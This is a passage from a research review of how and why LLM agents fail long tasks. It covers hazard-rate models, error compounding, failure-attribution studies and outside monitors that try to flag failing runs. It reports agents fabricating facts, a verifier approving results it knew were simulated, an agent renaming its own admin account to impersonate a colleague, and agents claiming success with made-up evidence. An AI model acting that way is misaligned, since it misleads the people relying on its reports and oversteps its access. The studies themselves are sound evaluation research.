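Mixed tasks also let an investigator compare failed and successful runs of the same task, which holds difficulty constant. Without repeated runs, the comparison has to be between different tasks, and their difficulty may differ. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found that agents were correct 90.2% of the time where they used much the same tools in the same order from run to run, and 61.2% of the time where they did not. Easier tasks might produce both a consistent order and correct answers, so this does not show that a consistent order makes agents more accurate.

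Lee removed that problem by comparing successful and failed runs by the same model on the same Toolathlon task. For each task, Lee listed the tools used in more than half of the successful runs by models from other families. Lee then scored each run's overlap with the list by dividing the number of tools that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either.

Successful runs had slightly more overlap than failed ones, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Halfway through the runs the difference was only 0.012, too small to distinguish from zero, and it became clear only towards the end. After one call outside the usual set of tools, the chance that the next would also be outside it was 22.7 percentage points higher. In an extreme case, the model GLM-4.6 had to create a milestone on GitHub, and its first five steps were identical in both runs. One run then wrote the required file and finished,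 while the other fetched a web page and made 32 more calls outside the usual set without writing the file.

Lee argues that gradual drift away from the usual path causes the failures, but the evidence for causation is weaker than the evidence for correlation. An agent that has already gone wrong may use unusual tools to try to recover, which would also make the difference in tool use appear late. Lee concedes that some unobserved difference between runs could affect both the tools and the outcome. The score also ignores what an agent does with its tools. Two runs that open the same invoice and the same contract get the same score, even if one writes down 30 April and the other writes down a different date.

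Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues asked whether a program outside the agent can predict during a run that the run will fail. Researchers grade such programs by AUROC, the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing scores 0.5, and published programs often score 0.85 to 0.94.

Two tasks from the software project Django show why these scores mislead. An agent solved one task in nine runs out of ten and the other in one run out of ten. A program that rates every run of the second task as risky, without examining any runs, scores 0.90 over the 20 runs. Within either task it scores 0.5, because it gives all ten runs the same rating. On 80,036 runs of a coding agent, a predictor that used only each model's failure rate on each task scored 0.945 overall and 0.5 within tasks.

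Most of the apparent ability to predict failure disappeared when the researchers compared only runs of the same task by the same model. For a group of older Llama models, programs that made predictions from the run so far scored 0.54 after five turns and 0.65 after twenty. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder, they stayed at about 0.5 throughout the first twenty turns. Using the model's internal activity hardly helped, with average scores of about 0.51 for the two models tested. Across 17 models, the failures of more capable models tended to be harder to predict.

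This fits Lee's finding that good and bad runs look alike for the first half, but it casts doubt on Lee's proposed remedy. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs with the least overlap, three quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. But nobody knows during a run when it is three quarters finished, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues show that checkpoints set at a fraction of a run's length give away information about its final length. One program scored 0.63 at a checkpoint a quarter of the way through, but 0.57 after a fixed number of turns, when it had seen about as much of the run.

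Weak early signals count against the judgment explanation, since an agent can't stop or ask at the right moment if nothing yet distinguishes a failing run from a good one. They don't rule it out, because the warning programs relied largely on surface features such as message lengths, repetition and error words, and the agent itself might notice a contradiction that they miss. Weak signals also matter only for decisions made during a run. How often an agent fails a particular task is much easier to learn, and that is enough to decide whether to give it the task at all. In simulations with recorded runs and a tight computing budget, choosing tasks by their expected chance of success and the computing they would need solved 162 of 500, compared with 53 when the agent took them in turn. Stopping unpromising runs early added nothing. For one of the models, the researchers estimate that early stopping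 would start to help only if the warning program scored between 0.84 and 0.93 at telling apart runs of the same task.

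## Testing whether errors add up as tasks get longer

Agents and people both fail more often on longer tasks. The obvious explanation is that longer tasks have more steps, and any step can go wrong. If that were the only cause, the chance of getting a single step right would be enough to predict an agent's success rate at any length. Departures from that prediction could be informative, because success should fall less with length for an agent that catches its own mistakes than for one that never does.

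### The compounding formula

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *r* and never recovers from an error. It gets through two steps with probability *r* × *r*, three with *r* × *r* × *r*, and so on:

chance of completing *n* steps = *r*^*n*

Here *n* is the number of steps, unlike the *n* in the formula for the chance of failure. The success rate drops to 50% after ln 0.5 / ln *r* steps, which is roughly 0.69 / (1 − *r*) when *r* is close to 1.

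| Success per step | 6 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 73.5% | 7.7% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 94.1% | 60.5% | 36.6% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.4% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 693 steps |

The invoice run had six steps, so an agent that got 95% of steps right would get about one payment in four wrong. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points to the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the 50% horizon (the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time) ten times as long.

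The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, however long the task. It also assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake at one step does not change the chance of a mistake at the next. Finally, it assumes that every error is fatal, meaning that neither the agent nor anyone else repairs it, and that generation quality explains every failure. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* bases its optimistic argument on this formula, but presents it only as an illustration and reports experiments in which accuracy per step does not stay constant.

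### A constant hazard rate

Real tasks do not come divided into equal steps. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, got around this by measuring the length of a task in minutes of human working time, as METR does. Ord's model has a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far, is always the same. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is then:

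*S*(*t*) = exp(−*λt*)

Here *λ* is the hazard rate. An agent's 50% horizon is its half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one task has a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a time horizon of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%. The second figure is about a quarter of the first instead of the predicted third, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error. He took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

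A constant hazard rate fit the human baseliners less well. They succeeded about half of the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate at 12 hours was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better than AI agents at correcting subtasks that had gone wrong.

### A hazard that changes during the task

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter and lets the hazard change as the task goes on:

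*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*λt*)^*κ*)

If *κ* is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If *κ* is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. If *κ* is above 1, the hazard rises. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) summarises the results as a *κ* between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

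These results changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord concluded that agents probably do not have a constant hazard, because *κ* was significantly below 1 for every model. Ord put *κ* at about 0.6 for most agents and noted that it had hardly changed as models improved. Progress had come from changes in *λ*, which lower the hazard by the same factor throughout the task.

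To see what *κ* does, take three workers who all have a 50% horizon of two hours:

| | *κ* = 1 (constant hazard) | *κ* = 0.6 (many agents) | *κ* = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 15 minutes | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| Success at 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success at 8 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 99% horizon | 1 minute 44 seconds | 6 seconds | less than 0.1 seconds |

A low *κ* helps on long tasks but hurts on short ones. The comparison of GPT-5 with the baseliners showed the same pattern, since the baseliners overtook the model only on long tasks.

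The 99% horizon in the last row of the table is extrapolated from a curve fitted mainly to tasks on which success is far from certain, so it shouldn't be taken literally. It implies that people can't be 99% reliable at anything that takes more than a fraction of a second, but they are on trivial tasks.

METR's logistic curve fits the same data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but its 99% horizon, the task length at which it predicts 99% success, is 20 times as long. The curves nearly coincide where success is moderately likely but diverge where almost every run succeeds, and METR has too few short tasks without flaws to show which is more accurate there. Ord finds the Weibull curve slightly more plausible before considering the data, but regards the 99% horizon as deeply uncertain.

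### Whether people are better at correcting errors

The hazard can appear to fall even if nobody corrects anything, so the low human *κ* is not proof that people have better judgment and complete long tasks because they notice and fix their mistakes.

Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. Its hazard is constant on each kind, with a half-life of eight hours on easy tasks and 30 minutes on hard ones. It completes 58% of one-hour tasks and 45% of two-hour tasks, so the second hour seems much safer than the first. By the eighth hour, the apparent hazard has dropped from 42% an hour to 8%, although the agent's hazard on each kind of task has stayed the same. The apparent hazard drops because nearly all of the long hard tasks fail, and the remaining successes come from easy tasks, on which the hazard was low from the start.

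Tasks of the same length do differ this much in METR's data, as GPT-5's repeated runs showed.

Mixing strong and weak workers has the same effect, as Ord pointed out in 2025. Each agent has its own curve, but METR's human curve pools many people. The human curve would therefore tend to flatten out more than the agents' curves even if every person had a constant hazard. Pooling alone could account for some or all of the difference between 0.37 and 0.6.

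Zhao proved that this ambiguity affects every curve of these kinds. A Weibull curve with a *κ* of 0.6 is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within individual tasks, if the tasks vary in difficulty in the right way. The same is true of any METR curve whose 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, including Claude Opus 4.6's. Collecting more data of the same kind would not resolve the ambiguity.

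Repeated runs can help, because they show how much tasks of the same length differ. With a constant hazard, succeeding at a one-hour task twice in a row is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind, since both require two hours without failure. The two-hour task is easier than the two separate runs if the hazard falls during a task, and harder if it rises.

When Zhao made this comparison with METR's repeated runs, no analysis gave clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the typical model on the January 2026 tasks, having to succeed twice lowered the success rate about as much as making the task 1.6 times as long. Doubling the length lowered it more, which suggests a rising hazard. The evidence for a rise is fragile, because when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people, none of the ten leading models could be distinguished from one with a constant hazard.

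The same comparison is hard to make for people because they would remember the task the second time. People may well be better than agents at correcting errors, but the shape of their curve is poor evidence that they are.

### The same steps in a longer task

Comparing two one-hour runs with a two-hour run makes sense only if the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. This is another form of the compounding formula's assumption of equal steps, and Zhao tested it directly.

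The test used chains of arithmetic. At each step, the model multiplied the previous result by one number from a list and added another. Each 24-step chain was identical to the first half of a 48-step chain, so any difference on those steps had to come from the longer task around them. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when another 24 followed. Zhao also tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on chains of 48 and 96 steps. Its success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in the longer chains.

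Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b. The added text was short, only 144 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) for Qwen3-8B. When Zhao gave that model steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate result, errors became as rare as in the short chains. In real work, someone would first have to verify the agent's intermediate result.

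These tests used arithmetic puzzles and small models, and nobody has run the same test on office work or software. But they show that a model can make more errors on a long task both because there are more steps and because it does the individual steps less well. A curve based only on final results can't distinguish this second effect from a hazard that rises as the model goes along.

### How past errors affect later steps

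*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested whether models can carry out a long task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even for Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this experiment, the chance of getting every turn right fell below 50% before turn 15. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, the formula predicts that this would happen at turn 69. Accuracy must therefore have fallen along the way, and the measurements for single turns confirmed it. The models were nearly perfect when they only looked up numbers or only added them, but they struggled to do both while keeping track of the total.

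Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation was getting longer or because it now contained mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and controlled what share were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower when the history contained more errors. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free, so length alone had little effect on them, but their accuracy also fell when the history contained errors. The researchers suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow a series of mistakes with another.

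The models in these tests answered immediately. When the researchers let Qwen3 models reason in writing before each answer, the effect disappeared: accuracy at turn 100 was stable even if every previous answer was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers, while GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176 and be right at least 80% of the time. Under the compounding formula, that would be one error in about 9,800 steps.

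This particular weakness may matter less now that leading agents reason before they act, but reasoning does not seem to protect models in general. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models problems from eight kinds of reasoning task, along with failed attempts at those problems. Performance dropped by 10% to 20%, and the errors in the new solutions were similar in structure to those in the failed attempts. The effect persisted even when a model had successfully verified its work. A failed attempt at the same problem is probably harder to ignore than an old running total, because it looks like a useful starting point.

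In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in an agent using the model Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They continued each unfinished run from the same situation, with the same number of actions left, but with different histories. They inserted one to three failed actions that had changed nothing in the simulated house into some histories, and neutral text of the same length into others.

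Three failed actions lowered the success rate by 8 to 9 percentage points, while equivalent neutral text lowered it by about 6. Across all comparisons, failed actions lowered it by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did. So past errors make later failure more likely, and the formula's assumption of independence is wrong, but much of the drop in this test came from the added length.

The experiment also suggests that ordinary runs can exaggerate the harm done by failed actions. Without any intervention, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of the runs that had no failed actions, but in only 6.7% of those where failed actions made up at least 40% of the text. This gap of 33 percentage points is far larger than the effect Wang and colleagues produced by inserting failures, although they never inserted more than three. Much of the gap probably exists because hard tasks cause both failed actions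 and failed runs.

### Whether every error is fatal

The remaining assumption, that a single error ruins the task, is the easiest to disprove. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 agent runs that contained errors. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they recovered from all their errors, 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. They therefore succeeded about one time in five even without repairing any errors. Recovering from only some errors was apparently no better than recovering from none, perhaps because one remaining error can be enough to block the task.

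The 40-point difference can't be attributed to recovery alone, because agents presumably recover more easily on tasks they were more likely to complete anyway. Also, not all models recover often. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B corrected about 19% of its erroneous steps on two tests of tool use, as judged by another model. For a model like that, treating every error as permanent is a tolerable approximation, though many permanent errors may do no harm.

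### Longer tasks in practice

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested the effect of length on more realistic work. They gave ten open models 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided equally into four ranges of human working time. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 completed runs. These are the success rates of five of the models in the simpler harness:

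| Model | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 2 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 93.9% | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 44.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.7% | 52.5% | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Average of all ten models | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |

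Khanal and colleagues' figures mostly show success declining more slowly than the compounding formula predicts, although they conclude that it declines faster. They count a task in the third range as four times as long as one in the first, so the formula predicts *r*^4, where *r* is the model's success rate on the shortest tasks. Only two of the ten models did worse than *r*^4. Measured by the time they take humans, tasks in the third range are at least six times as long as those in the first, and all ten models did better than *r*^6. As in METR's data, a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce this slower decline even if the models never recovered from errors.

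The type of work mattered more than its length. Scores that give credit for partial completion fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes require only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks of similar length. The same hazard rate per minute of human time can therefore correspond to very different failure rates per tool call, depending on the job.

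Scores on short tasks did not reliably predict which model would do best on long ones, so an employer who wants an agent for long jobs has to test it on long jobs. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B scored almost the same on the shortest tasks but were 20 points apart on the longest. Mistral Small 3.2 rose from eighth place to fifth. GLM-4.5 Air fell from first to fourth, although its lead on short tasks was too small to mean much.

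The study also found that the four strongest models had more variable results on long tasks than on short ones, while the weakest models had less variable results on long tasks. This follows largely from the success rates, because results vary most when success and failure are equally likely. A strong model's success rate gets closer to 50% when it drops from 93% to 83%, while a weak model's gets further from 50% when it drops from 18% to 5%. Khanal and colleagues instead call the strong models' higher variability a sign of capability.

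The second harness added a memory aid by letting the agent write notes to itself and displaying them again at every step. If agents fail long tasks because they lose track of what they have learned, this should have helped. It did not improve any model's partial-completion score on tasks of 30 minutes or more. Khanal and colleagues count six models as worse off and four as unaffected, though two of the six lost only 0.03 points. The biggest loss was 0.14, for Kimi K2.5. Writing notes uses steps and rereading them adds text, and the researchers had capped both. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this simple kind of notebook than against memory aids in general.

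Khanal and colleagues also recorded the share of runs that ended before the agent had finished the first subtask, which was usually the simplest. This share rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest for GLM-4.5 Air, and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. These early failures suggest that the longer tasks were often harder from the start, because errors that accumulate over a run should mainly cause failures in later subtasks. Khanal and colleagues, however, interpret the increase as a sign that one error leads to another.

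## Reading failed runs to find where the error began

Success rates show how often agents fail, but not what went wrong in a particular run. For that, someone has to read the trajectory, which is slow. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) needed 84 hours of expert time to label 184 failed runs. Their dataset, Who&When, comes from multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles work on a task and send each other messages.

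### Tracing a failure back to its start

The natural place to begin is the symptom, such as a wrong answer or a run that never finishes. But the symptom may be many steps away from the error that caused it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, set out a procedure for working back to the error:

1. Find the earliest error whose consequences reach the final result.
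2. Follow it through every step that reuses it, up to the step where the agent delivers the wrong result or the run ends.
3. Look for anything along the way that contradicted the error, and note whether an agent acted on it, mentioned it and carried on, or never mentioned it.
4. Note whether anyone flagged a problem, and whether the response removed the error.

In the invoice run, tracing the error back from the false final report leads to step 2, where the agent misread the contract. The confirmation page contradicted the report, but the agent never mentioned the page.

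Wang and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a stranger case from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then download it and start a server. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of searching for him. It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A shorter wait would not have got the question to Alex, though someone who saw only the end of the run might conclude that the agent waits too long. Two of the screens the agent saw contained evidence of the mistake.

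### The first errors in 95 failed runs

Wang and colleagues applied the procedure to 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Of these runs, 88 came from Who&When, where agents answer questions that require searching the web and working with files. In those 88, the first error came a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median distance from that error to the symptom was 67% of the run.

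| How the first error arose | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 | 42% |
| Fabricated fact, result or input | 25 | 26% |
| Misread or dropped observation | 10 | 11% |
| Faulty handover between agents | 8 | 8% |
| Fault in a tool or its interface | 7 | 7% |
| Defective instructions | 4 | 4% |
| Fault in an outside system | 1 | 1% |

These shares depend heavily on the system. Fabrication started 39% of the failures in CaptainAgent, where a manager assembles a new team for each question, but only 7% in Magentic-One, where an agent called the orchestrator leads a fixed team. In a fifth of the CaptainAgent runs, the failure began before the team started work, because the manager gave it a garbled question or a different one.

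In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared in the trajectory before the failure. In 60 of those 68 (88%), an agent had the evidence and did not act on it. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs one acknowledged it and continued unchanged. One verifier, an agent whose job was to check the others' work, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

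An agent or a tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%), and some response followed in 34, usually a new plan or another attempt. Four of these responses removed part of the wrong belief, but none removed all of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the assumption that had caused the problem, so the agents returned to the same loop.

The study found no response that worked, but its design almost guaranteed that result. Every run in the sample failed, and the procedure selects an error whose effects carried through to the failure, so it could not have selected an error that an agent fully corrected in time. The zero therefore doesn't measure how often agents repair their errors, and the 88% overstates how often they ignore evidence in general.

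The labels are also uncertain. Claude assigned all of them, and no human has checked a sample. Claude rated its own confidence as high for only 38 of the runs. The CaptainAgent teams ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so newer agents may well make different errors.

### Why a symptom label does not name a cause

Many studies sort failures by what visibly went wrong. The best-known set of labels is MAST, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). It has 14 failure modes in three groups: poor specification, misalignment between agents and weak verification. Cemri and colleagues developed it by reading 150 runs closely, and their full collection contains more than 1,600 labelled runs from seven systems. They warn that failures that look alike can have different root causes.

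The label "incorrect verification" covered failures that began in different ways. It applied to 44 of the 95 runs, and in all of them a verifier approved something wrong. Of these failures, 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, six with a corrupted handover, four with a misread observation and two with defective instructions. The verifier would have had to check where a number came from to catch a fabricated distance, and compare the question the team was answering with the one the user had asked to catch a corrupted handover. Telling the verifier to be more careful might not lead it to make either check.

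In these 44 runs, an agent did decide to check, but the checks were bad. That may have more to do with the verifier's skill or information than with its judgment about when to check, so the runs may not support the judgment explanation, even though the label makes it sound as if they do.

The number of failures counted as verification failures also depends on which set of labels an investigator uses. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) listed more than 60 named types of error or failure in 27 papers. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) uses a newer scheme for agents that don't share a workspace, and its labels match those in MAST only roughly.

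*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used a different set of seven labels. Its test, HORIZON, takes tasks that agents can do and makes them longer by adding steps or combining several tasks into one. A language model labelled the 1,995 failed runs, and its labels agreed closely with a person's on a sample of 40. Planning errors were the most common for both models tested, at 65% of one model's failures and 47% of the other's. It is unclear which models these were, because the main text names GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, while a caption with the same results names two older ones.

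The share of planning errors partly reflects how each task was set up. It was 37% for work on a computer's operating system and 95% for tasks with a simulated robot arm. In the robot tasks, the agent wrote a complete plan, which the simulator then carried out. The agent could not look at the result and adjust, so almost any failure would count as a planning error.

Two of HORIZON's published examples are nearly identical. In both, an agent on a shopping website reads that a cancelled order cost $365.42, then goes to the video games section instead of reporting the figure. One example is labelled "history error accumulation", while the explanation of the other is that the agent no longer had the figure in its working memory. Either explanation could be right, but the behaviour alone does not show which. An engineer would need to know, because a larger memory would help only if the agent had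 lost the number.

### Deciding which error to blame

Even a careful reader may find several errors in a run and have to choose between them. Zhang and colleagues look for the "decisive error", meaning one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If *Z* is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, an error at step *t* is decisive when:

*Z*(original run) = 1 and *Z*(run with step *t* corrected) = 0

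If several errors qualify, the earliest one gets the blame.

The definition assumes that all the later steps are corrected too. A harmless early slip that the agent soon repaired can therefore count as decisive, since correcting it and everything after it would also produce a success. The definition also depends on what would have happened after a correction, but the experts labelled the runs by reading them and did not correct any steps and run the agents again. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels.

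Zhang's experts and Wang, Wen and colleagues chose the same step in 40 of the 88 runs that both studies covered. The newer study placed the first error earlier in 37 runs, usually because the plan or a list of facts already contained the mistake that the labelled step acted on, and later in 11. In most of those 11, the labelled step was a real error, but the agents repaired it and a different error caused the failure. The study's count of responses does not include these repairs.

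Some failed runs have no single cause. In 34 of the 95 runs, a second, independent fault also contributed to the failure, so correcting the first might not have prevented it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per run for this reason.

In other runs, the final answer resulted from a software crash. Wang, Wen and colleagues repeatedly found this while reading the Magentic-One runs. The model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator and crashed it, and the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A text search found the crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When (45%), and 25 of those 26 ended with such an answer. In 21 of those 25, the experts who labeled the runs blamed an agent other than the orchestrator, most often the one that browsed the web.

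About 16 of the 95 annotated runs crashed before the agent finished, and the harness supplied the answer. The agents may have made real errors before the crash, but they may have left some evidence unused only because the run ended too soon.

Programs that look for the decisive error have improved but still often miss it. The best automatic method that Zhang and colleagues tested found the labelled step 14.2% of the time. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) report rates of 25% to 78% on the CaptainAgent runs and 22% to 34% on the longer Magentic-One runs. They say that language models tend to confuse symptoms with causes, which is another reason for a person to check the 95 annotations.

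### Comparing failed runs with successful ones

Who&When contains only failures, so it can't show whether successful agents make fewer errors or ignore less evidence. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers both failed and successful runs. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, attempted 89 command-line tasks in three harnesses, producing 1,184 failed runs and 610 successful ones. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, but people reviewed the runs and made the final decision on every label.

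They marked three points in each failed run. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. By step 7, the agent had made the error that decided the outcome in half of the runs. By about step 12, half of the runs had passed the point after which the agent never recovered. The first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16.

In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built a whole website in the wrong folder. The first visible sign of the mistake came at step 23, when the computer reported that the folder was not part of the project. The agent could have checked at any time before then which folder it was in.

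In 71% of the successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered. Visible signs of error appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Among the runs with these signs, agents responded to at least one before it was too late in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones.

This comparison supports the judgment explanation better than anything in the 95-run study, because it shows that agents often act on warnings and that runs in which they do tend to succeed. But the gap between 92% and 37% probably exaggerates the effect. For failed runs, Zhao and colleagues counted only responses made before recovery became impossible, which left many agents only a few steps to respond. Successful runs never reach that point, so agents in those runs had until the end. The successful runs may also have been on easier tasks, where the right response to a warning was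 more obvious.

Wang, Wen and colleagues found contradicting evidence in 72% of their failed runs, but if successful runs contain similar evidence about as often, its presence does not explain why a run failed. Nobody has searched successful runs for contradicting evidence with the same procedure, and the visible signs of error that Zhao and colleagues counted are not quite the same thing.

### How much hindsight helps

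A reader who knows that the payment arrived late will look for a date and easily notice 9 April on the confirmation page, though it was one detail among many during the run.

Zhao and colleagues measured how hard it is to spot failures without hindsight. They gave another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only the opening steps of 600 runs, half of which had failed, and asked it whether each run was already unrecoverable. When it flagged a run as unrecoverable, it was right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18% of the unrecoverable runs. Giving it the main requirements of the task raised this to 29%. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures while there was still time to recover.

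The list of requirements helped the monitor most with errors that look fine in isolation. When an agent had ignored a requirement, the monitor noticed 3% of the time without the list and 22% with it. An agent has the full instructions, so it might do better than this monitor, but it would be looking for a flaw in its own plan.

### What failed runs reveal about the two explanations

Apart from failures caused by outside systems, bad instructions or the harness, every failed run begins with a generation error that nobody catches in time. This follows from the formula for the chance of failure. Reading only failed runs will therefore always turn up support for blaming the original error and for blaming the failure to catch it.

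Zhao and colleagues classed the root cause of 57.9% of the decisive errors as "epistemic", meaning that the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misinterpreted it. They attributed another 32.8% to a lack of knowledge or skill. They conclude that agents fail more often because they misuse information than because they can't do the task.

Misusing information is not the same as poor judgment about when to check, though. Forgetting a requirement or misreading a message is a failure of generation quality, even if the agent has all the knowledge it needs. Sorted by the two explanations, the same errors look like this:

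| What the agent did | Share of decisive errors | Explanation it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Lacked the necessary knowledge | 24.0% | Generation |
| Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% | Generation |
| Chose a reasonable strategy but carried it out wrongly | 8.8% | Generation |
| Misread a result or error message | 4.4% | Generation |
| Acted on an unverified assumption | 30.7% | Either |
| Continued despite contrary evidence | 4.1% | Judgment |
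| Acted before basic verification | 3.7% | Judgment |
| Met an outside obstacle, or other | 9.4% | Neither |

On this count, generation accounts for about half of the decisive errors and judgment for between 8% and 39%, depending on how unverified assumptions are classified. These assumptions are hard to classify, as one case shows. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the error "sudo: not found", which meant that the program for running commands as an administrator was missing. Its next command created the folder it needed without sudo, but then used sudo for a second job and produced the same error. The agent wrongly concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder, and created it somewhere else. That wrong conclusion is a generation error, but the agent would have discovered it by checking whether the folder existed.

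The table covers only how the errors began. Agents had further chances to catch them and could also have stopped, but only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after recovery had become impossible. In 26% of failed runs, the agent reported success with made-up evidence, usually starting at or after that point. An agent that admitted it was stuck would still have failed the task, but a person would have known to step in.

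Asking for help would probably have prevented fewer of the failures in the 95-run study. The annotator found a failure to ask for clarification in 12 runs and judged that human review could have caught the error in 31, but it never considered human review the most direct remedy. However, the agents in these runs had no one to ask, and the results could be quite different for office work with vague instructions.

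Wang, Wen and colleagues estimate that an independent judge could have caught the error in 74% of the 95 failed runs by reading evidence the agents had left unused. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs, mostly because the agent would have followed the same faulty plan again. Both figures are the annotator's opinion, since nobody reran the agents with these safeguards. A judge might also see the evidence and fail to recognise what it means. The monitor in *Failure as a Process* missed at least 71% of the runs that could no longer recover.

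## Testing whether an agent knows when it will fail

An outside monitor misses most failing runs, but the agent itself may have more information than the monitor. If its confidence were lower on the tasks it would get wrong, it could hand those over and keep the rest. That would lower *n*, the chance that nobody steps in, even if its work got no better. Researchers test this by collecting a confidence score for each task and comparing it with the outcome.

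### Where the confidence score comes from

The easiest way to get a score is to ask the agent for its chance of success as a number from 0 to 100. The score can help people decide whether to give the agent the task if they ask before the run, whether to interrupt it if they ask during the run, and whether to review the result if they ask afterward.

Other scores don't depend on what the agent says. A language model picks each word fragment from options with different probabilities, and a run with many low-probability choices suggests uncertainty. Researchers can also train a small program on the model's internal state, the numbers it computes while writing, to recognise patterns that preceded failure in earlier runs.

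Rabanser and colleagues questioned the agents directly because users of leading commercial models usually can't see the models' probabilities or internal state. They did this after each agent had finished, with its full conversation history in view, and told it to consider whether it had run into errors and how clear the task had been.

### Calibration and discrimination

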